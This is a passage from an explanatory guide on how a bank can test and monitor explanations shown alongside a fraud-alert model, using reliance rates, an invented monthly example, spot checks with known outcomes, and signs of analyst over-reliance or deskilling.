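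Language models standing in for people are least dependable when two explanations are nearly equally good, which is when a builder most needs a test. They are better suited to dropping the weakest of several very different designs before a trial with people. Kenny and colleagues also recommend using them to supplement user testing rather than replace it. About 100 runs recovered 93% of the pairwise orderings that a language model gave with all its data, but a stable answer can still differ from what people would do.

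### Signs of failure in use

An explanation that passed its test can still fail later, as analysts get used to it or the bank retrains the model. The screen for the fraud alert already records a first view before it shows the score, so the bank can keep calculating both reliance rates as outcomes come in. Here is an invented example with the same number of disagreements in each month:

| | January | July |
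|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected after correct advice | 75 of 150 (RAIR 0.50) | 105 of 150 (RAIR 0.70) |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice | 80 of 100 (RSR 0.80) | 60 of 100 (RSR 0.60) |
| Net gain in right answers | 55 | 65 |

Overall accuracy has improved, but the analysts now abandon twice as many right answers because of the model. A manager who looked only at accuracy would miss this. If the model gets worse, or fraudsters learn which payments it misses, that number will grow quickly. A falling RSR is the earliest warning, and the bank should check which alerts and explanations were involved.

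Outcomes can take weeks to arrive, so the bank should also slip in some old alerts with verified outcomes that the model got wrong. With 50 such decisions a month and an RSR of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.06, so the bank could detect a drop to 0.6 but not one to 0.75.

Other signs are visible sooner. If analysts take only a few seconds over alerts that used to take a minute, or click "unsure" every time to reach the score, they have stopped forming their own view. If they follow high scores much more readily than low ones, the bank should check that the high scores are more often right. In Cau and Spano's trial, the odds that participants agreed with the model were about 3.4 times higher when it reported high confidence, although only half of the high-confidence predictions they saw were right.

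It is also worth continuing to show analysts the advice without the explanation on a small random share of alerts. If their decisions on those alerts become as good as on the rest, the explanation has stopped helping and only takes up time.

Analysts can also learn the wrong lessons from explanations, and this failure takes the longest to appear. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), a trial with 160 people, incorrect explanations led participants to reason in flawed ways and reduced their knowledge of how to do the task. A bank can check for this by giving analysts a few alerts each month with no score, ranking or past cases, and comparing their accuracy with what it was before they had the tool. If accuracy has fallen, the analysts need practice on cases with known outcomes, and the bank needs to find out which explanations misled them.
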